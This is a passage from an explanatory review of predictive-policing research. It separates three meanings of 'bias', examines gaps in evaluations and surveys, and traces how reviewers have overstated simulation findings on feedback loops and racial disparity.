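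The 2019 review's finding of no evidence for any drawback reflects a gap in the research and does not show that predictive policing has no drawbacks. The reviewers explain that the evaluations tested whether predictive policing produced the benefits its supporters expected, and did not look for harm. Their search also ended before Ensign and colleagues published their work on feedback. The reviewers asked others to fill the gap.

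Surveys of residents can miss harm as well. The National Academies found that place-based policing rarely damaged residents' opinions of the police in the short term. But most of the surveys covered the wider community without singling out the people officers had stopped. If officers stop 50 people in a neighbourhood of 5,000, a random survey of 200 residents would include about two of them.

### Three meanings of "bias"

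Reviewers also reach different conclusions because they use "bias" to mean unequal patrols, forecast errors or unequal treatment by officers. Alikhademi and colleagues quote a definition of fairness as the absence of "any prejudice or favoritism" based on people's characteristics, which could cover all three.

Suppose that in each of three cities, two neighbourhoods have the same population but the second has three times as much crime. Each city has twenty boxes to place:

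| City | Boxes | Forecast | Grounds for stopping people | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 15 | Correct | The same in both | Unequal patrol per resident |
| 2 | 10 and 10 | Wrongly shows equal crime | The same in both | Error |
| 3 | 10 and 10, by policy | Correct | Weaker in the second | Unequal treatment |

A researcher who measured patrols per resident would find a problem only in the first city, one who compared the forecast with true crime only in the second, and one who studied the reasons for stops only in the third. The Bogotá simulation measured error, and Mohler's fairness penalty targets unequal patrol per resident. Semsar and colleagues point out that the Los Angeles study measured bias in arrests, while the simulations mostly measured it in where the police went. A null result for arrests therefore does not contradict a finding of unequal patrols.

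Reducing one kind of bias can increase another. At the workshop, Ratcliffe described an algorithm that predicted victimisation more accurately when it included race. The designers turned race off by default, and Ratcliffe knew of nobody who had switched it on. Including race would have reduced error but made a neighbourhood's racial composition a reason to send police there.

Many formal definitions of fairness were also written for decisions about people. Alikhademi and colleagues describe one, equal opportunity, which requires a program to identify the same share of future reoffenders in each group. A version for maps might require a program to put a box on the same share of the blocks where a crime will happen in Black neighbourhoods as in White ones. Researchers could test this only against recorded crime, so unequal reporting would distort the test. They would also have to decide whether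 going without a box harms or benefits residents. Someone awaiting parole wants a low risk score, but residents of the same block may disagree about whether they want a patrol.

A National Academies committee considered disparities separately from their causes. It concluded that large racial disparities in police encounters are likely when police target high-risk places, but that the evidence did not show how much these disparities reflect statistical prediction, hostility, unconscious bias or something else. To find out, researchers would need a benchmark for how much contact to expect, based on where the police operated, what they did and how serious the local problem was. The committee found that no such benchmark was available and that population counts and broad crime figures were not adequate substitutes.

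The committee also describes how a map could lead to unequal treatment even if the officer is not prejudiced. American courts may accept weaker evidence about an individual as grounds for a stop if the police have designated the place a "high crime area". Two people who behave identically could then have different legal protection because one is standing in a marked area. The committee did not find enough direct evidence to say whether particular policing strategies lead to more violations of constitutional rights.

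### Tracing the claim about feedback loops

Reviewers often cite feedback loops as an established cause of racial disparity. Alikhademi and colleagues write in their conclusion that skewed data can "lead to police over patrolling in poor and minority neighborhoods", citing Ensign and colleagues and the Delhi study.

Ensign and colleagues modeled one officer and two areas, without including either area's racial composition or income level. The runaway feedback in their model depends on using only the officer's own discoveries as data. Adding accurate reports from residents, with equal weight, removed most of the error. They tested PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's drug records.

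The claim that feedback makes racial disparity worse combines two studies and goes beyond both. The racial part comes from Lum and Isaac, who found a racial disparity in a simulation without feedback. When they added feedback, they did not measure its effect on that disparity.

Earlier in their review, Alikhademi and colleagues keep more of the original conditions. They explain that the loop depends on officers' discoveries and describe the proposed correction. But they leave out the drug records and the effect of residents' reports, and introduce PredPol as software that the LAPD had used until recently. A reader could easily conclude that Ensign and colleagues had found a runaway loop in Los Angeles.

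Semsar and colleagues state the main conditions of earlier findings in their literature survey. They identify the Oakland work as a simulation of drug crime and distinguish the versions of the urn model that used discovered crimes from those that used reported ones. Their Baltimore study also directly tested the claim linking feedback to racial gaps, because it tracked both. The racial gap often widened, but officers did not always shift towards Black neighbourhoods.

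In simulations, a model trained mainly on crimes that officers discover themselves can keep sending patrols to the same places, whether or not those places have more crime. How this affects racial groups depends on where the patrols start and which crimes the model uses. None of the field studies in these reviews tracked how patrol records changed a deployed system's later forecasts, so the size of this feedback loop in a real city remains unknown.
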